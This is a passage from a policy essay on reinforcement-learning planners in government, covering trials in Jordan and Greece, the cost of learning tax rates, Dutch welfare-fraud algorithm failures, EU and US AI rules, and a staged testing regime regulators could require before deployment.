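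$$0.8\,p_d+0.05$$

If cash had a 60% probability of being the best option for a group, 53% of the group's new members got cash. Every option went to at least 5% of a group's new members, so the researchers could still measure its effect.

The algorithm learned from a short phone survey six weeks after people enrolled, which asked whether they had a paid job. The researchers also ran longer surveys after two and four months. The table gives the share of the control group with a job and the effect of cash in percentage points:

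| Survey | Syrians, control group | Syrians, effect of cash | Jordanians, control group | Jordanians, effect of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.7% | +1.3 | 6.8% | −0.1 |
| Two months | 9.1% | +5.2 | 12.8% | −0.7 |
| Four months | 5.2% | +3.8 | 14.4% | −2.5 |

Only the effects on Syrians after two and four months were statistically significant. After four months, cash had raised the Syrians' employment by about 70% and their earnings by 65%, which is a large effect for a payment worth less than a month's spending.

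The algorithm could not use this information, because it used only data from the six-week survey, in which no option clearly helped. It favoured help with planning for a while, but by the end it was giving the four options to similar numbers of people overall. Quinn and colleagues estimate that adapting the assignments raised participants' six-week employment by 0.2 percentage points compared with giving each option to an equal share of people, or about eight jobs among 3,770 people. The gain of one percentage point from targeting in their abstract is an estimate for a rule that gives every group its best option, and that rule was not applied to the participants.

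The six-week survey was too early, and it was also conducted by a stranger, whereas participants had already met the staff who conducted the later surveys. Quinn and colleagues think that many refugees concealed informal work from the stranger, which would help to explain why reported employment among Syrians in the control group more than tripled within a few weeks. Such concealment can corrupt the data an algorithm learns from, even when people do not know that the algorithm exists.

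If the algorithm had used the four-month survey instead, it could not have started to adapt until about week 17 of the roughly 40-week intake. The researchers also asked aid workers to forecast the results. The typical worker greatly overestimated the effects but correctly expected cash to work best, and the workers' ranking would have been a better guide than the first months of data.

### The price of learning a tax rate

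A government could try to learn a tax rate in the same way, by charging different people different rates and watching what they do. Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy (2024), in *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare*, show that this is harder than an ordinary bandit problem, where the algorithm observes its reward, such as whether a traveller tests positive. A tax authority can see whether someone buys a taxed product but not how much they benefit from it. The researchers warn that an algorithm setting unemployment benefits to maximise employment rather than welfare might do so by making unemployed people as miserable as possible.

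Suppose a city has to choose between charging €5 and €20 for a permit. At €5, 90% of residents buy one, and at €20, 40% do. The higher fee raises revenue from €4.50 to €8 per resident. The 40% who still buy pay €15 more, which comes to €6 per resident. The 50% who would buy only at €5 go without, and lose whatever the permit was worth to them above €5. Their loss ranges from almost nothing, if the permit was worth barely more than €5 to them, up to €7.50 per resident, if it was worth nearly €20. For a city that values a euro in residents' pockets at half a euro of revenue, the higher fee is better by €0.50 per resident in the first case and worse by €3.25 in the second.

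To find out which case applies, the city has to charge some people fees between €5 and €20. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that an algorithm sometimes has to do this even when all the rates in between are clearly worse than the two candidates. They measure *regret*, the total welfare lost compared with charging the best single rate from the start. In the worst case, regret after $T$ people grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for an ordinary bandit with a fixed set of options. To cut the average loss per person to a tenth, a bandit needs 100 times as many people, and the tax authority needs 1,000 times as many. The tax authority can learn at the faster rate if people's preferences are stable and welfare rises smoothly to a single peak, but it may not know in advance whether these conditions hold.

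The proof also assumes that people arrive one at a time and that each responds only to their own tax rate. With a million people, the average loss shrinks to about 1% of its initial scale. A government that sets one national tax rate a year has 100 observations after a century. If it learned at the same speed, its average loss would be about 22% of the initial scale. Even that estimate is optimistic, because taxpayers can shift income between years.

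### Welfare checks in the Netherlands

Two Dutch systems for checking benefit claims provide evidence about what happens when a program learns from an agency's own records. They predicted which claims were likely to contain errors or fraud, but did not use reinforcement learning.

Amsterdam built its system, Smart Check, to avoid the mistakes of other governments. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by journalists who have investigated fraud detection in five European countries, reports that Rotterdam never tested whether its model singled out vulnerable groups and that France's social security agency never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, described Smart Check in the national register of algorithms. According to the entry, the system used 15 pieces of information to decide which applications for social assistance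 needed a closer look, the city had trained it on historical data, and an employee would examine each application it flagged.

Amsterdam revised the model after early tests revealed bias. When the city then tried it on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm*, 2025), and the city dropped the system. The result was expensive and disappointing, but the pilot was successful because it revealed a fault that tests on old data had missed, and the city found it before putting the system into routine use.

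The other case did much more damage. Dutch tax authorities selected childcare benefit claims for investigation using a risk model that kept adjusting itself based on experience. Amnesty International describes a "discriminatory loop" in which the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often, with no meaningful human oversight. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

Such a loop can sustain itself. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, 5% of which contain errors. Inspectors have always distrusted the northern district, so they check 200 claims there and 100 in the south. They find ten errors in the north and five in the south. A program that divides next year's checks in proportion to the errors found will again send 200 to the north and 100 to the south, and the results will seem to confirm that the north is twice as bad. If the program instead sends every check to the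 district where more errors were found, it will get no more data from the south.

The records are misleading because they contain only errors that somebody looked for. An agency can break the loop by checking a random sample of claims in both districts, which would reveal the same 5% error rate in each. Eva did something similar by continuing to test travellers from countries that seemed safe. An RL planner trained on an agency's past checks would start with the same bias as these predictive systems, and its own decisions would preserve that bias unless someone required it to explore.

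### From separate people to a whole country

*Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the field, singles out Eva as an impressive nationwide deployment but, like the surveys described earlier, identifies no lockdown that relied on RL alone. Caution partly explains the difference, but national decisions are also much harder to learn from.

A call to one mother has little effect on whether another mother listens, so ARMMAN's first trial produced 23,003 nearly independent observations in seven weeks. Eva yielded more than 450,000 test results in 88 days, each available within two days. A central bank gets one slow result at a time, so a real trial of two interest-rate rules could take more than a century. At worst, exploration wastes some of ARMMAN's calls, whereas a central bank that tried a bad interest rate could cause a recession.

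Governments can reduce the problem by giving different regions different rules, but this helps less than the number of people suggests. If $k$ regions have $m$ people each, the trial is worth about as much as one with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

separately assigned people, where $\rho$ measures how similar outcomes are within a region. Take 20 regions with 100,000 people each. If $\rho$ is 0.01, these two million people are worth about 2,000, and if it is 0.1, only about 200. The second figure is more likely in an epidemic, because one outbreak can infect a whole region. Regions also affect one another, since people who live under a strict rule can shop, work or catch the virus in a region with a looser one.

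A programme for individuals can turn into a national policy if it grows large enough. The Jordan trial compared people who got cash with people who did not, in a country with about 660,000 registered Syrian refugees. Some refugees who found work with the help of the cash may have taken jobs that other refugees would have got. In a trial of this size, the people who lost out would mostly be outside the sample, so the measured effect would be the same whether the cash created employment or only redistributed it. If the government gave cash to every refugee, they would all be competing for the same jobs with the same help, and an algorithm trained on the trial would have no data on the result.

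## What regulators should require before deployment

Existing rules are strictest for planners that decide who gets a benefit or a health service. These are also the easiest to test, because an agency can try them on some people before others. The rules mostly leave out planners that would set taxes or interest rates, for which a proper trial is nearly impossible. A regulator who wants good evidence before a planner makes any decisions therefore has to ask for more than the law requires.

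### The rules in late 2026

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to uses it lists as *high-risk*. These include systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mentions social security, housing assistance and support in illness, old age or unemployment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs.

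These duties will not apply to this part of the list until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in service by the new date get a grace period as long as their design does not change. It is unclear whether retraining a planner every week counts as a design change.

The European Commission's examples of programs outside the entry include one that matches people with suitable support services and one that only suggests which official should assess an application. A program that decided who was eligible for a COVID-19 booster would probably be covered. Tax schedules, interest rates and lockdown orders are not covered, because they don't assess anyone's eligibility. The same heading covers three other uses, but these concern credit scores, insurance and emergency calls, according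 to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A separate entry covers health risks posed by people entering a country, so Greece's border-testing program would probably count as high-risk if it started under these rules.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets rules for US federal agencies. It names reinforcement learning and does not exempt any system for being simple. Its stricter requirements apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, health, safety or access to services. Human oversight alone does not exempt a system from these requirements.

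Agencies must test a high-impact AI system before deployment, compare its expected benefits with those of the existing process, and get a review from someone who did not help develop it. They must then monitor the system and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these steps, and they must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

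The words "principal basis" can be read narrowly. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management concluded that AI tools that support the evaluation of job applicants probably do not need the extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. An agency could likewise argue that a planner only supports its decisions.

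A federal agency that based epidemic restrictions on a planner would have to follow the memo. But the memo does not bind the states, which ordered most American lockdowns, or Congress, which sets federal tax rates.

Interest rates are a harder case because it is unclear whether the memo binds the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the target rate. The memo covers independent regulators, and a planner that set interest rates would affect access to credit, which is part of the definition of high-impact AI. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* shows that its Board of Governors accepts that it has to comply, and the Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum* (2026), updated in October, still cites the memo. (The new title follows a September executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced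 the term "artificial intelligence".) However, the committee also includes presidents of regional reserve banks.

Britain relies mainly on guidance for civil servants. Under the Treasury's *Aqua Book*, departments should name someone responsible for each important model, check the model in proportion to the risk, and report its uncertainty. The *Magenta Book*, the Treasury's guide to evaluation, recommends that departments plan, before a policy starts, how they will measure its effects. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish descriptions of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. All three would be relevant to a planner that advised ministers on taxes or lockdowns, but none sets a level of performance it must reach. They are aimed at government departments and their agencies, so they may not cover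 a planner used by the Bank of England, which sets interest rates independently.

Financial regulators have more detailed standards for models, but these are for commercial banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that large banks examine a model's assumptions, compare its output with real outcomes and let independent experts challenge the model. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and "agentic" AI. It also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, which leaves out most of the harm a bad public policy could do.

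| Rules | Individual benefits and health services | Tax schedules | Epidemic restrictions | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Inside from December 2027 if the system judges eligibility | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| OMB memo | Inside for federal agencies if AI is a principal basis | Outside when Congress decides | Inside for federal agencies, outside for states | Unclear |
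| British guidance | Inside | Inside for departments' analysis | Inside for departments' analysis | Outside |
| Federal Reserve model guidance | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside, except for banks' own models |

The gaps are understandable because legislatures already vote on taxes and hold central banks accountable for interest rates. But a parliamentary debate is unlikely to reveal that a simulator has cause and effect backwards.

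### Tests before the planner sees a live decision

The tests below are listed roughly from least to most expensive. A planner that fails one should go back to its developers before anyone pays for the next.

The agency should first publish the reward, because a planner with the wrong goal can do well on every test of competence. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a format that records what a system optimises and why, which failures its designers expect, whom it affects and what would prompt an update, with a log of changes. A regulator should also ask for a list of the outcomes that the reward omits and the people who would suffer if those outcomes got worse. The planner passes if an outsider can calculate the reward for any past week, an accountable official has signed off the reward's weights, and someone independent measures the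 real outcome in a way that the planner cannot influence.

A published reward can reveal the trade-offs a planner would make, as it does for the one Abdollahi and colleagues trained on COVID-19 data from 186 countries. Its reward adds the fall in infections to half the fall in deaths and half the rise in recoveries. With these weights doubled to avoid fractions, each new case subtracts two points, a recovery adds one back, and a death subtracts one more. A case that ends in recovery therefore loses one point overall and a fatal case loses three, so the planner would allow one extra death to prevent four infections that end in recovery, a trade few health ministers would approve. The reward also leaves out all the economic and social harms of restrictions.

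This omission makes the planner's behaviour look odd. With no penalty for restrictions, we would expect it to choose the strictest ones, but it never chose a strict lockdown. It chose a moderate lockdown with suspended flights 57% of the time and suspended flights alone 41% of the time. Abdollahi and colleagues describe this as a learned preference for balanced measures, but a reward that doesn't penalise lockdowns gives no incentive for balance. A more likely explanation is that strict lockdowns appeared useless or harmful in the data, perhaps because governments ordered them when infections were already climbing. The training may also have produced a poor rule.

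The second requirement is therefore that developers state the basis for every causal effect the planner relies on. Engineers in the RL tradition tend to take the workings of the environment as given, as Rawat observes, so a developer may never have asked where the effects in the simulator came from.

For each causal effect the planner relies on, the agency should give a plausible range and state whether the estimate comes from a randomised trial, a natural experiment, past records or someone's judgement. It should then test whether the planner still does better than current practice with the effect set at each end of that range. If it doesn't, the agency needs better evidence or should leave the decisions that depend on that effect to officials. OMB requires agencies to assess whether their data are fit for purpose, but it does not ask them to state the basis of each causal claim.

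Next, the planner should be tested in models that it never trained in. The regulator should choose these models and include some in which people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Suppose rule A improves results by 20% in ten models and worsens them by 40% in an eleventh, while rule B improves them by 8% in all eleven. Rule A has the higher average, at about 15%, but nobody knows which model is closest to reality. The regulator should prefer B unless it has good grounds for dismissing the eleventh model. A planner passes if its loss in the worst credible model stays within a limit agreed in advance. It should also outperform the best simple rule that analysts can find with a similar effort, since several of the planners described above outperformed only weak alternatives.

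The agency should then pay people to find ways of gaming the rule. For a tax schedule, tax lawyers and accountants should do this alongside simulated taxpayers. When they find a loophole, the agency should close it or calculate how many people would have to use it for the planner to do more harm than good. If a new benefit rule saves €50 million a year and each person who exploits it costs €2,000, the saving disappears once 25,000 people do so. With two million claimants, that is one in 80, so the rule should not be deployed unless the loophole is very hard to use. OMB lists manipulation as a source of risk but does not mention searching for it in any of its seven required practices.

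### Tests on past records and live decisions

The planner should then be back-tested on past decisions, with bounds on the results that account for hidden confounding. Before seeing any results, the agency should interview the officials who made those decisions and use their answers to set the assumed limit on hidden confounding. Otherwise, a developer could choose whichever limit makes the planner look good.

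Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, recommend asking how much of the data really bears on the new rule. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

where $w_n$ is the weight that off-policy evaluation gives to record $n$. Suppose 990 records have a weight of 0.1 each and ten have a weight of 50. The weights add up to 599 and their squares to about 25,010, so the effective sample size is about 14. The agency has a thousand records, but the estimate is about as reliable as one based on 14.

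The standard for passing a back-test should depend on whether a trial can follow. If one can, the back-test only has to show that the records do not rule out a benefit, because the trial will determine whether there is one. If no trial is possible, even the most pessimistic estimate within the bounds should be better than current practice. Few planners that make a long series of decisions are likely to meet this stricter standard.

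Regulators should require an advice-only period in which the planner makes recommendations and officials still make the decisions. Before officials choose, the planner should record its recommendation and a forecast of what would happen under each option. The agency can later check the forecasts only for the options officials chose, so this stage can expose a bad model but cannot prove that the planner's choices would have been better.

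Testing a planner's forecasts may also take years. Suppose a committee meets eight times a year, and at each meeting the planner gives a range for inflation that should be right 80% of the time. After five years, about 32 of the 40 ranges should have been right. A planner with accurate ranges would get 26 or fewer right only about 2% of the time, so that result should count as a failure. In practice the test is weaker, because one oil shock can make several forecasts in a row wrong.

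For at least part of this period, officials should write down their own decision before they see the planner's advice. Otherwise the agency cannot tell whether they agree with the advice or just follow it. A planner passes if its forecasts are reliable and if independent experts, after reviewing the cases where its advice differed from the officials' decisions, find no recommendation that would have been clearly dangerous.

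If the planner passes, the agency can begin a randomised trial or a staged rollout in which chance determines who gets the new rule first. The agency should name the main outcome and the stopping rules before it starts. If it checks the results five times and stops as soon as one check meets the usual 5% standard, a planner with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time. A standard of about 1.6% at each check brings that overall risk back to 5%. Stopping for harm should require less evidence than stopping for benefit, since ending a useful trial early usually does less damage than continuing a harmful one. The planner passes this stage if it improves the outcome itself, not just the reward, and does no serious harm to any group that the agency named in advance.

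After deployment, the agency should keep a small random share of people, perhaps 5%, under the old rule. Without them, it could not tell whether a change in results came from the planner or from something else. The agency should also switch the planner off in a rehearsal to check that the old procedure works, because staff who have not made a decision themselves for three years may struggle to take over in a week. OMB requires a fail-safe only "when practicable".

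Retraining can make all earlier evidence out of date. OMB requires a reassessment after a significant modification, which it defines as one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. But a planner that retrains every week may change through small steps, none of which seems significant. The agency should freeze the rule between reviews or limit in advance how far retraining can move it. Outsiders can check this using the log in a reward report.

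### A health call programme

A programme that telephones new mothers, such as ARMMAN's, can go through every required stage. Suppose it can call 30% of the women enrolled. When it publishes its reward, which counts women who listen to the messages, the programme would have to state that the reward omits health itself, the time of women who don't want a call, and anyone without a phone.

A maternal health programme that uses a planner to choose which women to call can easily measure the effect of its calls by calling some women at random and comparing them with others. It can also use the random calls to back-test the planner, because it knows the exact chance each woman had of being called. It can test the planner on women who enrolled in a different year or region. Mothers have little reason to game the system, but health workers might if their managers judged them by the planner's score.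 For example, they could ask women to let the programme's messages play without listening to them. For a month or so, the planner can draw up its list while staff keep calling women in turn.

The trial is meant to test whether the planner's choices improve health more than calling women in turn does. Comparing only the women who got calls under each method can't answer this, because the planner deliberately picks different women, who might have been healthier or sicker anyway.

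Suppose 24% of women would still be taking calcium tablets without a call. Suppose also that calling women in turn raises this by four percentage points among those called, while calling women chosen by the planner raises it by eight. The programme could assign women at random to the two methods and interview everyone, including women who got no call. But only 30% of each group get calls, so the rates for the whole groups would differ by just 1.2 points. By the formula used above for comparing interest-rate rules, detecting that difference would take about 21,000 interviews per group, or 42,000 in total.

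A cheaper design is to let each method select a group of women and then withhold the call from a random half of each group. The programme can then estimate the effect of calls under each method and compare the two effects, which differ by four points. This takes about 3,800 interviews in each of the four resulting groups, or about 15,000 in total.

A programme with hundreds of thousands of participants could manage that. A small charity might not, and it would be unreasonable to forbid the charity from using the planner for that reason. If the planner's choices turn out to be no better than calling women in turn, the loss is some wasted calls. The charity could run the smaller trial that measures listening, publish the result with its limits and keep a random group for comparison. A regulator should be stricter if the planner decided who got a hospital bed.

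### An interest rate rule

A planner for interest rates can pass some of the same tests. The central bank can publish the loss function with its weights and list what the function leaves out, such as how a recession affects different households. The bank can also test the planner's rule in models built by other economists, although rules that did very well in one fitted model of the economy have done badly in others.

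The causal evidence is weaker for interest-rate policy. Surprise rate changes provide some evidence about the effects of small changes, but not about a rule that responds much more strongly than any central bank has. The search for gaming would have to include financial markets. If the planner uses market prices to predict inflation, traders will set those prices partly according to what they expect the planner to do. Prices may then stay stable because traders trust the planner to act, and that stability may lead the planner not to act.

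A back-test would probably leave bounds too wide to rule out harm. Advice-only use can go ahead, but the next stage, a randomised trial, cannot, because it could take more than a century. A staged rollout within one country isn't possible either, since everyone who uses the currency faces the same policy rate. If the central bank followed the planner for a year, it would not know what would have happened otherwise. It also could not easily undo the effects, because people's inflation expectations would not return to normal on the day it dropped the rule.

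The planner should therefore never get past the advisory stage on the evidence now available, however well it does in simulations. Some uses remain justified:

- The committee can look at the planner's recommendation alongside those of the Taylor rule and other simple formulas. Staff should show what the planner recommends when they train it in several different models, because a wide spread is a useful warning in itself.
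- Staff can use it to look for errors in their own models, as Flak did.
- Economists can turn any insight from the planner's behaviour into a simple rule, which the committee would adopt, if at all, on its own judgement.

The committee should be most sceptical of recommendations far outside past practice. It should also keep a record of the meetings where the planner's recommendation differed from those of the other rules. If the committee follows the planner almost every time they differ, the planner has become the principal basis for its decisions, whatever its official status.

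Existing disclosures might not show how often officials follow an AI system's recommendations. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists a forecasting tool in the division that supports monetary policy. The tool has been in use since 2019 and estimates the probability of an economic event over the next twelve months. The Board classifies it as not high-impact and gives "n/a" as the justification. That classification is probably right for a forecast that economists combine with many others. But a system that recommended interest rates could receive the same label with as little explanation, and the public would not learn how often the committee followed it.

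### Emergencies, existing policies and consent

The strongest argument against this sequence is that delay can kill people. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research in which making policy slightly more responsive reduced COVID-19 deaths by 14%, more than vaccinating half the population did. An authority that spent two years validating a planner could not have used it during most of the pandemic.

Whether a short delay is worthwhile depends on how confident the authority already is. Suppose an outbreak will last 20 weeks. Compared with current policy, a good planner would save 100 lives a week and a bad one would cost 150. A four-week test can tell which one the authority has. If $p$ is the probability that the planner is good, the expected number of lives saved is

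$$20\,\bigl[100p-150(1-p)\bigr]\ \text{without the test},\qquad 16\times 100p\ \text{with it.}$$

Testing first is better unless $p$ is above about 88%. When $p$ is 50%, immediate use loses 500 lives on average, while testing first saves 800. Real tests are less reliable than this one, which lowers the threshold, but the simulated results so far don't justify nearly 90% confidence in any epidemic planner.

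Most of this work can also be done before an outbreak. A health authority can publish the planner's reward function, check the causal evidence and test the planner in models it wasn't trained on, then update the disease's characteristics when an epidemic starts. If an epidemic starts before this work is finished, the authority can still use the planner in a limited way. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks may use a model before validating it when the need is urgent, with closer monitoring and limits on its use. OMB allows waivers when compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, but agencies have to recertify them only once a year. A waiver for an epidemic planner should expire after a few weeks unless officials renew it with new evidence.

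A second objection is that existing policies never passed such tests, and that scrutinising only new ones would leave bad old policies in place. No government ran a randomised trial of its income tax schedule, and officials chose many COVID-19 restrictions quickly and with little evidence.

Regulators should compare a planner with what the government does now, rather than require it to be safe in some absolute sense, so the current policy should go through the same models and back-tests. OMB takes a step in this direction by asking agencies to assess the potential impacts of both using and not using AI. Where current practice is arbitrary, such as phoning people in alphabetical order, regulators should not require much evidence before a planner replaces it.

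Regulators should not always require the same evidence for a policy designed by people and one designed by a reinforcement learning planner. People have already adapted to an old tax schedule, and decades of records show roughly what happens under it. A planner is also more likely than a committee to find a rule that exploits an error in the simulator. The further the planner's rule is from anything a government has tried, the more evidence a regulator should demand.

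The third objection is that governments should not experiment on people without their agreement. An agency can often ask for consent to calls and other personal services. OMB's exemption for pilots requires that people be able to opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, generally requires informed consent when providers test high-risk systems on people before putting them into service. But if wary people refuse, the agency learns only how the rule works for more trusting people, and the results may differ when it applies the rule to everyone.

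People cannot opt out of a regional lockdown or a new tax rate, so a legislature can authorise a trial in place of individual consent. Finland's parliament passed a special law for its basic income experiment in 2017 and 2018, in which 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people had to take part. They could not lose much, since the payment roughly matched their existing benefit and they kept it if they found work. A trial of a stricter lockdown or a higher tax would impose real losses on the people selected. A law authorising one should specify who can be included, how much they can lose, when the trial ends and how the government will compensate them. If a legislature would not approve those terms, it should not let the planner impose the same losses on the whole country without a trial.
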